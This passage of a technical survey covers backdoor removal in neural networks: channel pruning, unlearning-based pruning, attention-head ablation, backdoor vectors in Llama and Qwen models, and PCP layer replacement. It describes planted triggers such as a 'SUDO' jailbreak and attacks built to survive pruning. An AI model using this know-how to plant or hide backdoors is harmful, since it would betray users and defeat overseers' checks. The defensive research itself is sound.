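Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) calculates this bound for every channel in a layer, takes the mean μ and standard deviation s, and removes any channel whose bound is above μ + u·s. It uses no images and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. To check the reasoning, Zheng and co-authors added the trigger to test images for a backdoored ResNet-18 and measured how much each channel's activation changed. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high bounds.

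Suppose a layer has five channels with bounds of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation about 0.80. With u = 1.5, the threshold is 2.6 and CLP removes the last channel. With u = 3, the threshold is 3.8 and CLP removes nothing, even though the last channel is about three times as sensitive as the others.

The outlier raises the mean and the standard deviation that CLP uses to judge it. One channel among K can be at most √(K−1) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 2 when K is 5, so CLP with u = 3 could never remove a channel from such a small layer. Real layers usually have dozens or hundreds of channels, which makes the limit less of a problem, but several outliers together can still raise the threshold enough that CLP removes none of them. If the five bounds were 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 3.0 and 3.0, the mean would be 1.8 and the standard deviation 0.98.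 Even u = 1.5 would then give a threshold of about 3.3, and CLP would keep both channels with bounds of 3.0.

### Neurons exposed by unlearning and relearning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deliberately damage a copy of the network to make the backdoor visible. Their method, RNP, works as follows:

1. **Unlearn.** Train the copy to be wrong on clean images until its accuracy is no better than chance. The images contain no trigger, so this mainly damages the clean task and leaves the backdoor in place.
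2. **Recover.** Freeze the damaged weights θ̂ and learn a mask m, with one number between 0 and 1 per filter, that minimises the loss L(m⊙θ̂) on the same images.
3. **Prune.** Remove from the original network the filters whose masks fell below a threshold.

Unlearning can change each weight separately, but recovery can only scale down whole filters. If recovery could also adjust single weights, it would undo the damage without showing which filters to prune. Both steps are necessary. On one backdoored ResNet-18, recovery without unlearning left the attack success rate at 100%. Pruning straight after unlearning, without recovery, brought it to 0% but cut clean accuracy from 93.4% to 40.5%.

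According to Li and colleagues, the masks pick out the right filters because the unlearned network reuses its backdoor neurons to make up for the clean features it lost. They also found that this network tends to give the attacker's label to every clean image. This may explain the masks' success more simply, because a mask that can only turn filters down would restore accuracy fastest by turning down the filters that push towards that label.

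### Results in the original papers

The table gives averages over all the attacks in each test, except for Fine-Pruning, which was tested against one attack per network. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of everyday photographs, and ImageNet-12 is a 12-class subset of a larger collection.

| Method | Test | Clean data | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
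| Fine-Pruning | Faces | Validation set | 100% → 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | Spoken digits | Validation set | 77% → 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | Traffic signs | Validation set | 99.1% → 28.8% | 84.9% → 87.3% |
| ANP | CIFAR-10, 6 attacks | 500 images | 97.6% → 1.2% | 94.0% → 92.5% |
| CLP (u = 3) | CIFAR-10, 7 attacks | None | 98.7% → 2.8% | 94.0% → 93.4% |
| CLP (u = 5) | Tiny ImageNet, 7 attacks | None | 97.5% → 1.9% | 63.4% → 62.4% |
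| RNP | CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 500 images | 96.3% → 5.0% | 93.5% → 92.2% |
| RNP | ImageNet-12, 5 attacks | 500 images | 93.9% → 8.9% | 89.0% → 85.9% |

These rows do not give a reliable ranking, because the attacks differ and the same method can perform very differently when different groups test it. Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both ran Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 500 clean images, against an attack called WaNet that slightly warps the image. Zheng and colleagues measured an ASR of 1% afterwards, while Li and colleagues measured 69%. Li and colleagues also found that Fine-Pruning raised the ASR from 72% to 85% against an attack designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network.

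### How much to prune

Every one of these methods ranks neurons and then needs a cut-off. Li and colleagues varied RNP's threshold on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, whose trigger is a small fixed patch:

| Threshold | Neurons pruned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
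| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

The ASR barely changes at first, then falls sharply between 23 and 41 pruned neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can see only the last column, which shows no sharp change at that point. If they were willing to lose one percentage point of accuracy, they would stop at 23 neurons and keep a backdoor that works 81% of the time, whereas accepting a two-point loss would take them to 41 neurons and make them almost entirely safe. Li and colleagues generally allowed a drop of about two points. They report that thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 gave the best results across attacks, but on this network 0.65 was still far too low.

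A threshold carries over between networks better than a fixed percentage of neurons does. Wu and Wang found that ANP thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 worked on four architectures, although the right percentage to prune differed between them. CLP's cut-off, u, carries over less well. Values between 3 and 4 generally worked, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the other architectures. CLP can run without data, but a defender with no data cannot check whether u suits the network.

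Published benchmarks can make this choice look easier than it is. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, audited BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of attacks and defences, and found that it picks ANP's threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real defender can't measure. To measure how much defences damage a network, they also applied them to "twins", which are networks trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to produce a working backdoor. ANP lowered the twins' accuracy by 2.5 points with the benchmark's threshold, and by 6.4 points with a rule that never used attack success.

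The twins had no backdoor to remove, so at least some of the accuracy loss usually attributed to backdoor removal has another cause. Fine-Pruning lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data, and by 0.3 points with all of it. But Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the accuracy of networks that the benchmark had left under-trained, whether or not they had a backdoor. The traffic-sign detector's rise from 84.9% to 87.3% after Fine-Pruning may have a similar cause.

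### Whether backdoor neurons are separate from useful ones

Li and colleagues write the assumption behind pruning as a sum. Training on poisoned data minimises

L_clean(θ_c) + L_backdoor(θ_b),

where θ_c are the neurons for the clean task and θ_b those for the backdoor. They allow the two sets to overlap. If the overlap is small, a defender can remove θ_b at almost no cost. If it is large, every removal damages the clean task.

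A low attack success rate (ASR) after pruning is weak evidence that the backdoor is separate from the network's normal function. A better test is how much clean accuracy remains. Wu and Wang also ranked neurons with a version of their method that left out the perturbations. Removing just over 5% of neurons in that order also stopped the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell substantially. Many different edits can produce the intended change, much as Wang and Veitch found with randomly chosen attention heads.

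By that test, backdoors from ordinary poisoning often look separable. In the table above, removing 41 neurons, less than 1% of the network, stopped the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including all four pruning methods. Many of those attacks use triggers that people can't see, or make triggered inputs resemble clean ones in the network's activations. They still left prominent backdoor neurons in the weights, and defences that operate on the weights could generally find them.

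Backdoor neurons are harder to separate from useful ones when the attacker poisons fewer images. On CIFAR-10, RNP left clean accuracy at 92.2% with 5,000 poisoned images, 84.8% with 500, and 56.3% with 250. ANP did worse with 250 poisoned images, bringing the ASR to zero but leaving accuracy at 14.4%, not much above the 10% of random guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that a lightly trained backdoor is better hidden among useful neurons.

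But when 1% of the images (about 500) had the trigger, CLP cut the ASR of the same kind of backdoor to below 3% and kept accuracy above 93%. The neurons were apparently separable in that case, and ANP and RNP failed to find the right ones. The same caution applies to an attack called FC, which makes the internal representations of poisoned and clean images collide. ANP left its ASR at 75% and lowered accuracy by almost 13 points, while RNP cut the ASR to 1.8% and lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

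Small networks may be an exception. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, both methods stopped the BadNets backdoor, but accuracy fell from 76.7% to 65.6% with RNP and to 34.3% with ANP. A network with less spare capacity may have to use the same neurons for classification and the backdoor. But small size alone doesn't explain the loss, since RNP lowered accuracy by only about one point on MobileNet-V2, another small network.

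#### Attackers who expect pruning

An attacker can also try to prevent this separation. In the first paper on the subject, Liu and colleagues trained networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. This is possible because a backdoor doesn't need its own neurons. It can depend instead on how strongly a neuron fires, or on suppressing neurons that clean inputs use. Pruning alone failed on these networks. In the face recogniser, the ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%.

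To counter backdoors designed to survive pruning, Fine-Pruning also fine-tunes the network on clean images. If clean images activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, this training changes those neurons' weights. Fine-Pruning cut the ASR of these backdoors to 0% for faces and digits, but only to 36.6% for traffic signs. An attacker who expected only fine-tuning would do better to put the backdoor in neurons that clean images rarely activate, but pruning removes those neurons. For the digit recogniser, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 43.5% for the ordinary attack and 52% for the one designed to survive pruning, while pruning and fine-tuning together left 2% and 0%.

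Later attackers have had more success at evading pruning. Xu and Koffas built an attack that spreads the backdoor across the network by stopping any small group of neurons from standing out. It resisted pruning and fine-tuning defences better than 12 existing attacks. An attacker who writes a backdoor into the weights by hand can also choose which neurons carry it.

Li and colleagues tested RNP against two attacks they had designed to conceal backdoor neurons. RNP reduced the ASR to 13% and 18%, compared with 25% and 54% for ANP, but they acknowledge that more advanced attacks could break it. Defenders can make fine-tuning more aggressive, for instance by adding random noise to the weights first, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the network had learned, so the defender would in effect be training a new network from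 scratch.

### Pruning in transformers and generative models

Defenders still use these methods as standard baselines. The 2025 paper *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* includes all four among the eight removal methods it tests. Most evidence that they work still comes from small convolutional classifiers, and results on other models are less encouraging.

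Most transformer layers have no convolutional channels, so researchers usually prune neurons in the MLP layers instead. *CatBack* (2025) tested this on two transformers that classify rows of tabular data. Removing up to 90% of these neurons and then fine-tuning often left the ASR high. The defense worked on one of the two models for smaller datasets with only two classes, but failed when the dataset was large.

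In text classifiers, pruning weakens backdoors without eliminating them. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested triggers that included sentence structure and writing style, which can't be detected from any single word. Its two best methods, one guided by gradients and one by reinforcement learning, kept clean accuracy between 91% and 93%, but 28–36% of triggered inputs were still misclassified. Ordinary mistakes would account for some of these, but probably not most, because clean accuracy was so high.

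Not every backdoor collapses suddenly, as the ones Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues studied did. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) applied Fine-Pruning to a model that generates small molecules. Removing 10%, 20% and 30% of the neurons left attack success rates of 95%, 67% and 54%. Without the trigger, 97% of the molecules the model generated were still valid at 20% pruning, but only 86% were at 30%. No amount of pruning in that range would have made the model safe while preserving its quality.

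Moving a method to a new kind of model also means tuning it again. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP to models that answer questions about images, and edits only the adapter, where the backdoor is. It sets ANP's perturbation limit ε to 0.012, about one thirty-third of the value Wu and Wang used. It sets Fine-Pruning's cut-off by clean performance, removing as many neurons as possible, up to 95%, while performance stays within 2.5% of its starting level. As the RNP thresholds showed, a rule of this kind protects normal behaviour, but the defender can't use it to check whether the backdoor is gone.

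Researchers disagree about how concentrated a backdoor is in these larger models. *CatBack* suggests that pruning fails on complicated datasets because more of the network's neurons help represent them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) relies on the opposite assumption for language models. It weakens only 0.1% of neurons on average, instead of deleting them.

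## Removing a backdoor by disabling attention heads or subtracting a direction

A trigger word is usually some distance from the position where a language model predicts the next token. Only attention heads can carry information between positions, so a backdoor with such a trigger has to work through them. Heads are also few enough to test one at a time. Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, has 1,024 heads but more than 350,000 MLP neurons.

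### Heads that attend to the trigger

At each position t, a head gives every position k that it can see a weight

α_tk = exp(q_t · c_k) / Σ_j exp(q_t · c_j),

where q_t is a vector computed from position t (the query) and c_k is one computed from position k (the key). The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is an average of information from those positions, weighted by α. A head that attends strongly to a trigger must therefore attend less to everything else.

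Some attention heads in backdoored text classifiers concentrate their attention on the trigger. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) compared a backdoored encoder (a transformer that turns a text into a vector for a classifier) with a clean one on the sentence "I love the cf music", where "cf" was the trigger. The position that supplies the classifier's input attended strongly to "cf" in the last four layers of the backdoored encoder, but never did in the clean one. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) found the same concentration in backdoored versions of BERT, a widely used encoder, but only on triggered inputs. The concentration varied greatly between heads and was clearest in the top 1% of them.

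A head can attend to a token without affecting the prediction much, so *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* also calculated attribution scores, which estimate how much each connection between tokens contributes to the prediction. In the heads whose attention shifted to the trigger, the trigger's attribution rose too. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2026) based the defence in *Unmasking Backdoors* on a similar pair of signals, attention and gradients.

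These signs are weaker when the trigger isn't a single word. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested PURE, an existing defence that prunes heads with an abnormal focus. After PURE was applied to a BERT sentiment classifier, the attack still succeeded 17% of the time with a word trigger and 35% with a trigger based on sentence structure. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to attention spreading over many tokens when the whole sentence is the trigger.

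### Ranking heads by their effect on the output

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, ranked heads by how much they contribute to the attacker's output, whatever they attend to. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, another language model of similar size, on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. Each model received three backdoors in separate experiments:

- **Label change:** lines of verse around a sports story make the model classify it as world news.
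- **Fixed output:** the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model answer any request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."
- **Jailbreak:** the word "SUDO" makes the model comply with harmful requests.

The ranking is a form of activation patching that starts from a clean input and inserts activity from triggered ones:

1. Run the model on 96 triggered inputs and average the output of each head at the last token position. Call this average ā_ij for head j in layer i.
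2. Run the model on a clean input x, replace the head's output with ā_ij and measure how much more probable the attacker's output y′ becomes.
3. Average this increase over the clean inputs and rank the heads by it.
4. Set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered inputs and measure the ASR.

Yu and colleagues call the increase in step 2 the causal indirect effect:

CIE = P(y′ | x, a_ij = ā_ij)^(1/|y′|) − P(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|),

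where |y′| is the number of tokens in y′. The exponent corrects for length. If a model gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.001, but its tenth root is 0.5 again. The measure is also cheap, because a model can score a known sentence in one pass, whereas measuring the ASR means generating every response token by token.

Steps 1 to 3 test whether a head is sufficient to promote the attacker's output, and step 4 tests whether the top heads are necessary. Most heads had almost no effect in the first test, but one head in layer 30 of the Llama-2 model with the fixed output raised the probability per token by about 20% on its own.

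The abstract of *Backdoor Attribution* claims that disabling about 3% of heads cuts the ASR by over 90%. In Llama-2-7B, 3% is about 32 heads, the largest number that Yu and colleagues tested. Their full results are less uniform:

| Model | Backdoor | ASR, no heads zeroed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | Relative cut with 32 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | Label change | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
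| Llama-2-7B | Fixed output | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Label change | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed output | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

The reduction averaged 54% and exceeded 90% in two of the six cases, both in Llama-2-7B. In four cases, the backdoor still worked on about a third or more of triggered inputs.

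The table also shows the limits of ranking heads by their individual effects. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the eight top-ranked heads barely weakened the label-change backdoor, but zeroing 16 cut its ASR to 29%. Other heads could apparently carry the signal until enough were zeroed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR of the fixed-output backdoor rose when the number of zeroed heads increased from 16 to 32. Some of the additional heads may have been suppressing the backdoor, although Yu and colleagues used only 256 test inputs, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

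### Subtracting and adding a backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues also combined the top heads into a single direction in the residual stream. Their backdoor vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads on triggered inputs:

V_b = Σ ā_ij, over the top 32 heads.

They subtracted V_b from the residual stream at the last token position after one chosen layer to suppress the backdoor, and added it there to activate the backdoor without a trigger. As a control, they built vectors the same way from ten random sets of 32 heads. The table gives the result at the layer where each intervention worked best. Before the addition, the ASR on clean inputs was zero in every case.

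| Model | Backdoor | Triggered inputs: before → after subtraction | Subtracting a random-head vector | Clean inputs: after addition | Adding a random-head vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | Label change | 100% → 1.6% | 92.3% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed output | 100% → 4.7% | 89.8% | 66.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8% → 0.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% | 6.7% |
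| Qwen2.5-7B | Label change | 91.9% → 0% | 89.7% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed output | 100% → 25.0% | 93.4% | 48.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9% → 55.9% | 73.1% | 26.6% | 0.6% |

Subtracting the vector suppressed four of the backdoors almost completely, but the Qwen jailbreak still worked more than half the time. Yu and colleagues think the vector may work less well in Qwen because its attention heads share some parameters.

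The same recipe failed when it used random heads, which partly answers Wang and Veitch's objection that editing randomly chosen heads can work as well as editing localised ones. But heads with large outputs may be more likely to rank highly, so V_b could also be longer than the random vectors. A control vector of the same length as V_b would show how much the direction itself matters.

Subtracting V_b cancels the trigger's effect on the 32 heads but, like zero ablation, also removes what they would have contributed without a trigger. Subtracting the difference between their average outputs on triggered and clean inputs would be more selective. On the Llama-2 jailbreak, subtraction worked best at layer 16, before any later heads had added their output, and had almost no effect after layer 27. Subtraction is therefore better understood as changing the input that later layers respond to than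 as cancelling the heads' outputs.

Subtracting V_b at run time leaves the whole backdoor in the weights. An operator who can't tell which inputs contain the trigger would have to subtract V_b on every input, but Yu and colleagues tested subtraction only on triggered ones. Both zeroing and subtraction depend on ranking the heads, which requires triggered examples and the attacker's output.

### Reworded refusals and clean inputs

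*Backdoor Attribution* does not report, in its main text or appendices, how the model performs on ordinary tasks after either intervention. The abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the retitled version on the programme of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, repeats the claim about 3% of heads and does not mention such a test.

This omission is serious because of how Yu and colleagues count successful attacks. They count the fixed-output attack as successful only if the response contains the exact sentence, so a refusal in different words counts as a repair. They count the jailbreak as successful if the response contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, so an edit that made the model refuse every request would appear to remove the jailbreak completely.

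An independent replication, published online as *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, examined the fixed output in both models. Its author first reproduced the main results, using inputs that were not in the fine-tuning data. Another language model then labelled each response as good, strange, wrong or refused. Its labels matched the author's own on 256 of 280 responses.

With 32 heads zeroed, the Llama-2 model gave the exact sentence on 65% of triggered inputs, close to the 69.5% that Yu and colleagues reported. But it refused about 99% of the requests, so by this measure the edit barely weakened the backdoor. In 58 of 256 responses, the model gave some version of "We are sorry" instead of the exact sentence.

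Subtracting the vector worked better, but much less well than the ASR suggested. The ASR was lowest when the author subtracted the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2, but 69.5% of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Yu and colleagues describe the vector as changing a single hidden state. If it changes only the position from which the model predicts its first token, it might remove the opening "I am" while the trigger still produces the rest of the refusal. Subtracting at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20 and fewer than half as many refusals.

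To compare the two views, the replication defines a behavioural attack success rate:

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the edit) / (share expected without the trigger).

When edited at its best layer, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered inputs, compared with an expected 65.6%, so its BASR was 54%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 20.7%, 73.8% and 72%. Subtraction restored 46% of the good answers that the trigger had suppressed in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen2.5-7B, while it reduced the ASR by about 95% and 75%.

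Zeroing heads also made both models give fewer good answers and start refusing harmless requests on inputs without the trigger. In Qwen2.5-7B, this decline started with two zeroed heads, before zeroing brought any real benefit on triggered inputs. The heads probably also have ordinary uses, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found for triggers that switch a model's language.

The replication tests only the fixed-output backdoor, the one for which exact matching is most misleading. It does not test the label change or the jailbreak in Llama-2, the two cases where zeroing heads cut the ASR by over 90%.

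### Searching for a group of heads

Ranking heads individually can miss a group whose members matter only together. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as *Backdoor Attribution*, searched for a whole group at once. The method gives each component a mask of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). Gradient-based training can't adjust a number that jumps between 0 and 1, so the method stores a continuous value for each mask, rounds it when the model runs, and calculates the gradient as if the value hadn't been rounded. This technique is called a straight-through estimator.

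The training objective has three parts. With the selected components removed, the model should respond normally with or without the trigger. The selected components alone should reproduce the backdoor, and there should be few of them. Training used only 100 examples, but it needed the trigger.

The main comparison of components used Llama-3.1-8B and a three-word trigger that makes the model refuse. Removing 37 of the 1,024 heads (3.61%) cut the ASR from 100% to 6.6%. On questions from a dataset not used to plant the backdoor, it fell to 14.4%. Accuracy barely changed on school mathematics problems (72.5% before and 72.9% after) or on exam questions from many subjects (68.8% and 68.1%), but it fell from 56.6% to 53.7% on a test of everyday situations. The responses to triggered questions also shared far more wording with the reference answers, with the overlap score rising from 3 to 63, so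 the model was not just refusing in other words.

Masking individual neurons in both the attention and MLP layers worked even better than masking heads. Removing 0.42% of these neurons lowered the ASR to 0% on one dataset and 0.4% on the other, with similar benchmark results. Heads may be too coarse a unit, because disabling one also removes parts unrelated to the backdoor. Neuron masks were less effective when the same model had a backdoor triggered by poetic style, leaving an ASR of 15%, and 30% on news stories from another source.

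*SafeSeek* also shows that a low ASR is meaningless if the edit ruins the model's other abilities. Without the straight-through estimator, the search found neuron masks that reduced the ASR to 0%, but the model then solved none of the mathematics problems and scored 25.9% on the exam questions, about the same as guessing among four options.

These results are better than those from ranking heads, but the two studies used different models and triggers, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from searching for a group of heads.

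### Retraining suspicious heads

Jin and colleagues looked for a sign of a backdoor that doesn't depend on attention concentrating on a single token. They found that many heads in backdoored models behave alike when the trigger is present, perhaps because the trigger is so easy to detect that heads that normally respond to different things all respond to it. For each head, they recorded how much the generated tokens attended to each prompt token, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of heads (1 means the same pattern of attention). In a Llama-2 model with a word trigger, the most similar 1% of pairs had similarities above 0.915 on clean inputs and above 0.992 on triggered ones. For a trigger based on sentence structure, the figures were 0.885 and 0.972.

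Similar heads may be harmless, so Jin and colleagues combine similarity with importance. They estimate a head's importance, G, by multiplying its output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The safety score is

S = 1 − [λ · (highest similarity to another head) + (1 − λ) · G/G_max],

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. A head is suspicious if S is below a threshold τ and safe if S is above 1 − τ. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, for example, a head with a similarity of 0.98 and 80% of the maximum importance scores 0.11 and is suspicious. A head with values of 0.3 and 20% scores 0.75 and is safe.

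The method then trains the suspicious heads to imitate the average attention pattern of the safe ones, minimising

L_align = Σ ‖A_h − Ā_safe‖², over the suspicious heads,

where A_h is a head's table of attention weights. Fine-tuning on a few clean examples follows, with a learning rate 40 times higher for safe heads than for suspicious ones, so that it doesn't restore the backdoor. The method is therefore targeted fine-tuning, not a weight edit.

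This scheme counts a head as "safe" if it is both unusual and unimportant. Alignment therefore trains the suspicious heads to copy heads that the model hardly uses, which could remove useful functions along with the backdoor. Consistent with this, on a BERT sentiment classifier with a word trigger, alignment alone cut the ASR from 99.7% to 18.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 83.4%. Fine-tuning alone kept accuracy at 92.4% but left an ASR of 53.4%. Using both gave an ASR of 11.2% and an accuracy of 91.1%.

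Across 20 combinations of classifier, task and attack, the full method left an ASR between 10% and 30%, compared with 21% to 58% for Fine-Pruning. Some of the outputs still counted as successful attacks must be ordinary mistakes. A classifier that is wrong on 9% of clean inputs may well show an ASR near 11% with no backdoor left. Ordinary mistakes don't explain the worst result, a Llama-2 topic classifier with an ASR of 30% and a clean accuracy of 80%, unless most of its errors happened to produce the attacker's label.

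Jin and colleagues propose monitoring the similarity between attention heads as the model processes real inputs in batches. When the similarity rises abnormally, the defender uses the input that caused the rise to find and realign the suspicious heads. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, but the backdoor stays in the model until a triggered input arrives.

### Planting a known backdoor to expose an unknown one

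Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, proposed a method for removing a backdoor when the defender doesn't know the trigger and has no input that contains it. The defender plants two new backdoors in the suspect model, both with a harmless output such as "What can I say", and then trains the model to ignore those two triggers. This training is meant to remove the unknown backdoor as well.

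This could work if the model comes to treat all triggers alike. To encourage that, Lin and colleagues add a term to the first round of training that pulls the two known backdoors together in the final layer. For every example with a known trigger, it penalises

‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²,

where h is the residual stream at the end of the final layer and μ₁ and μ₂ are its averages for the two triggers. Two-dimensional plots of these vectors showed examples with the attacker's trigger gathering near the defender's, although their paths through the middle layers differed. The attacker's trigger also began to produce the defender's output. Some closeness in the final layer is unsurprising, since vectors that lead to the same next word should resemble each other there. The more useful finding is that the new output carried over to a trigger that the defender had never used.

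In the second round, the defender trains the model to give normal answers to the known triggers. Lin and colleagues tested this on three language models with word, phrase and paragraph triggers that made each model begin its answers with "Aha". The average attack success rate fell from 95–99% to 3–6%, and clean accuracy did not fall on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left average success rates of 41%, 90% and 90% on the three models. The method was weaker against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still worked 23% of the time.

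#### Critical layers that move

Lin and colleagues disabled heads before and after the first round of training to find out what that round does inside the model. They shrank the products q_t · c_k almost to zero, rather than setting a head's output to zero, so that the head attended equally to every position available to it. The head still passed information on but could no longer pick out the trigger.

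One test used a jailbreak backdoor that an attacker had planted by corrupting the human feedback used in training. The table shows how far the ASR fell when they disabled one head at a time, averaged over the heads in each layer:

| Fall in ASR | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before planting | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
| After planting | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

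The critical layers changed from 5 and 11 to 7, and layers 4 and 6 also had large effects. In a Qwen2.5-7B model with a different backdoor, the critical layer changed from 18 to 4, which also contained the critical heads of the newly planted backdoors.

Effects this large are hard to reconcile with other work. An average fall of 97% means that disabling almost any single head in layer 5 stopped the backdoor. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the top-ranked head for their Llama-2 jailbreak, the ASR fell only from 76% to 61%, and no early head in Gaperon accounted for more than about 3% of the language switch. The studies used different types of backdoor and disabled heads in different ways, but neither difference obviously explains such a gap.

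The original mechanism may have stayed in layers 5 and 11, unused. After the first round, the attacker's trigger produces "What can I say?". This reply contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as a successful jailbreak under the keyword test that Lin and colleagues describe for these models. The later measurements may therefore reflect the old trigger activating the new backdoor through the new backdoor's heads.

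Either possibility is a problem for someone who edits a fixed list of heads. If an editor identifies layer 5 as critical and the model then goes through a round of training like this one, disabling a head there would reduce the ASR by about 22% instead of 97%. A backdoor vector built from the old model's heads could become outdated in the same way. If the old connections survive, an editor who works only on the new critical heads might leave those connections in the weights.

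Lin and colleagues used training designed to bring backdoors together, so ordinary fine-tuning may have less effect on which heads are critical. But the critical heads could still change, so anyone who fine-tunes a model after locating its backdoor heads would have to repeat the search on the new weights before disabling any.

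## Replacing a module to weaken, restore or alter a backdoor

Switching off an attention head removes everything the head does, including functions the backdoor doesn't depend on. Lamparth and Reuel (FAccT 2024) instead replaced whole MLP layers with simple substitutes, each with only one or two adjustable settings. If ablating a layer stops the backdoor and a substitute restores it, the substitute probably reproduces what the backdoor depended on in that layer. Adjusting the settings can strengthen or weaken the backdoor, or change which inputs produce the attacker's output.

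### Principal component projection ablation

Lamparth and Reuel's method, principal component projection (PCP) ablation, works on any attention or MLP layer. Let h be the vector that enters the layer at some token position, and let f(h) be the layer's output, which has the same length.

1. Run the model on a set of inputs, some of which contain the trigger, and record f(h) each time.
2. Subtract the average output and find the principal components. The first is the direction along which the outputs vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Write them as vectors a_1, a_2, … of length 1.
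3. Keep a small number r of these directions.
4. Replace the layer with

f_PCP(h) = Σ σ_i (a_i · h) a_i, over the r directions.

The product a_i · h measures how far h points along a_i, and the scaling factor σ_i sets how much of that amount the replacement outputs. The data determine the directions, so an editor can adjust only the scaling factors.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, and a single direction a = (0.6, 0.8) with σ = −0.5 replaces the layer. For h = (1, 2), the dot product a · h is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Multiplying by σ gives −1.1, so the output is −1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.66, −0.88).

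The model adds this output to the residual stream. If we ignore GPT-2's rescaling of the stream before each layer, the new stream is (0.34, 1.12). Its component along a has halved from 2.2 to 1.1, and its component at right angles to a is still 0.4. More generally, a replacement with one direction multiplies the stream's component along that direction by 1 + σ. A positive σ strengthens the component, σ = −1 removes it, and anything lower reverses it.

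The replacement is therefore far simpler than the layer. A standard MLP layer in GPT-2 Medium has about 8.4 million weights, while a replacement with two directions has 2,048 numbers from the data and two scaling factors. The replacement's output still depends on the input, whereas mean ablation gives later layers the same vector for every input.

### Finding the backdoor in toy models

Lamparth and Reuel first trained tiny transformers from scratch, each with 338,000 parameters, three layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. The training data were sequences of words without grammar. In one version every word was positive or negative, and in another some were neutral, with 250 words for each sentiment. The model only had to learn that the next word would have the same sentiment as the last. In 3% of the sequences, negative words followed a trigger word that was itself positive.

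The negativity score measures the backdoor as the share of negative words among the model's ten highest-scoring next words, averaged over 50 two-word inputs of each type. After a positive word and the trigger, the score was 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and 0.23 in the three-sentiment model. Most of the top words were still positive, possibly because the trigger also appeared in clean sequences, where positive words followed it, as "love" does in the paper's example.

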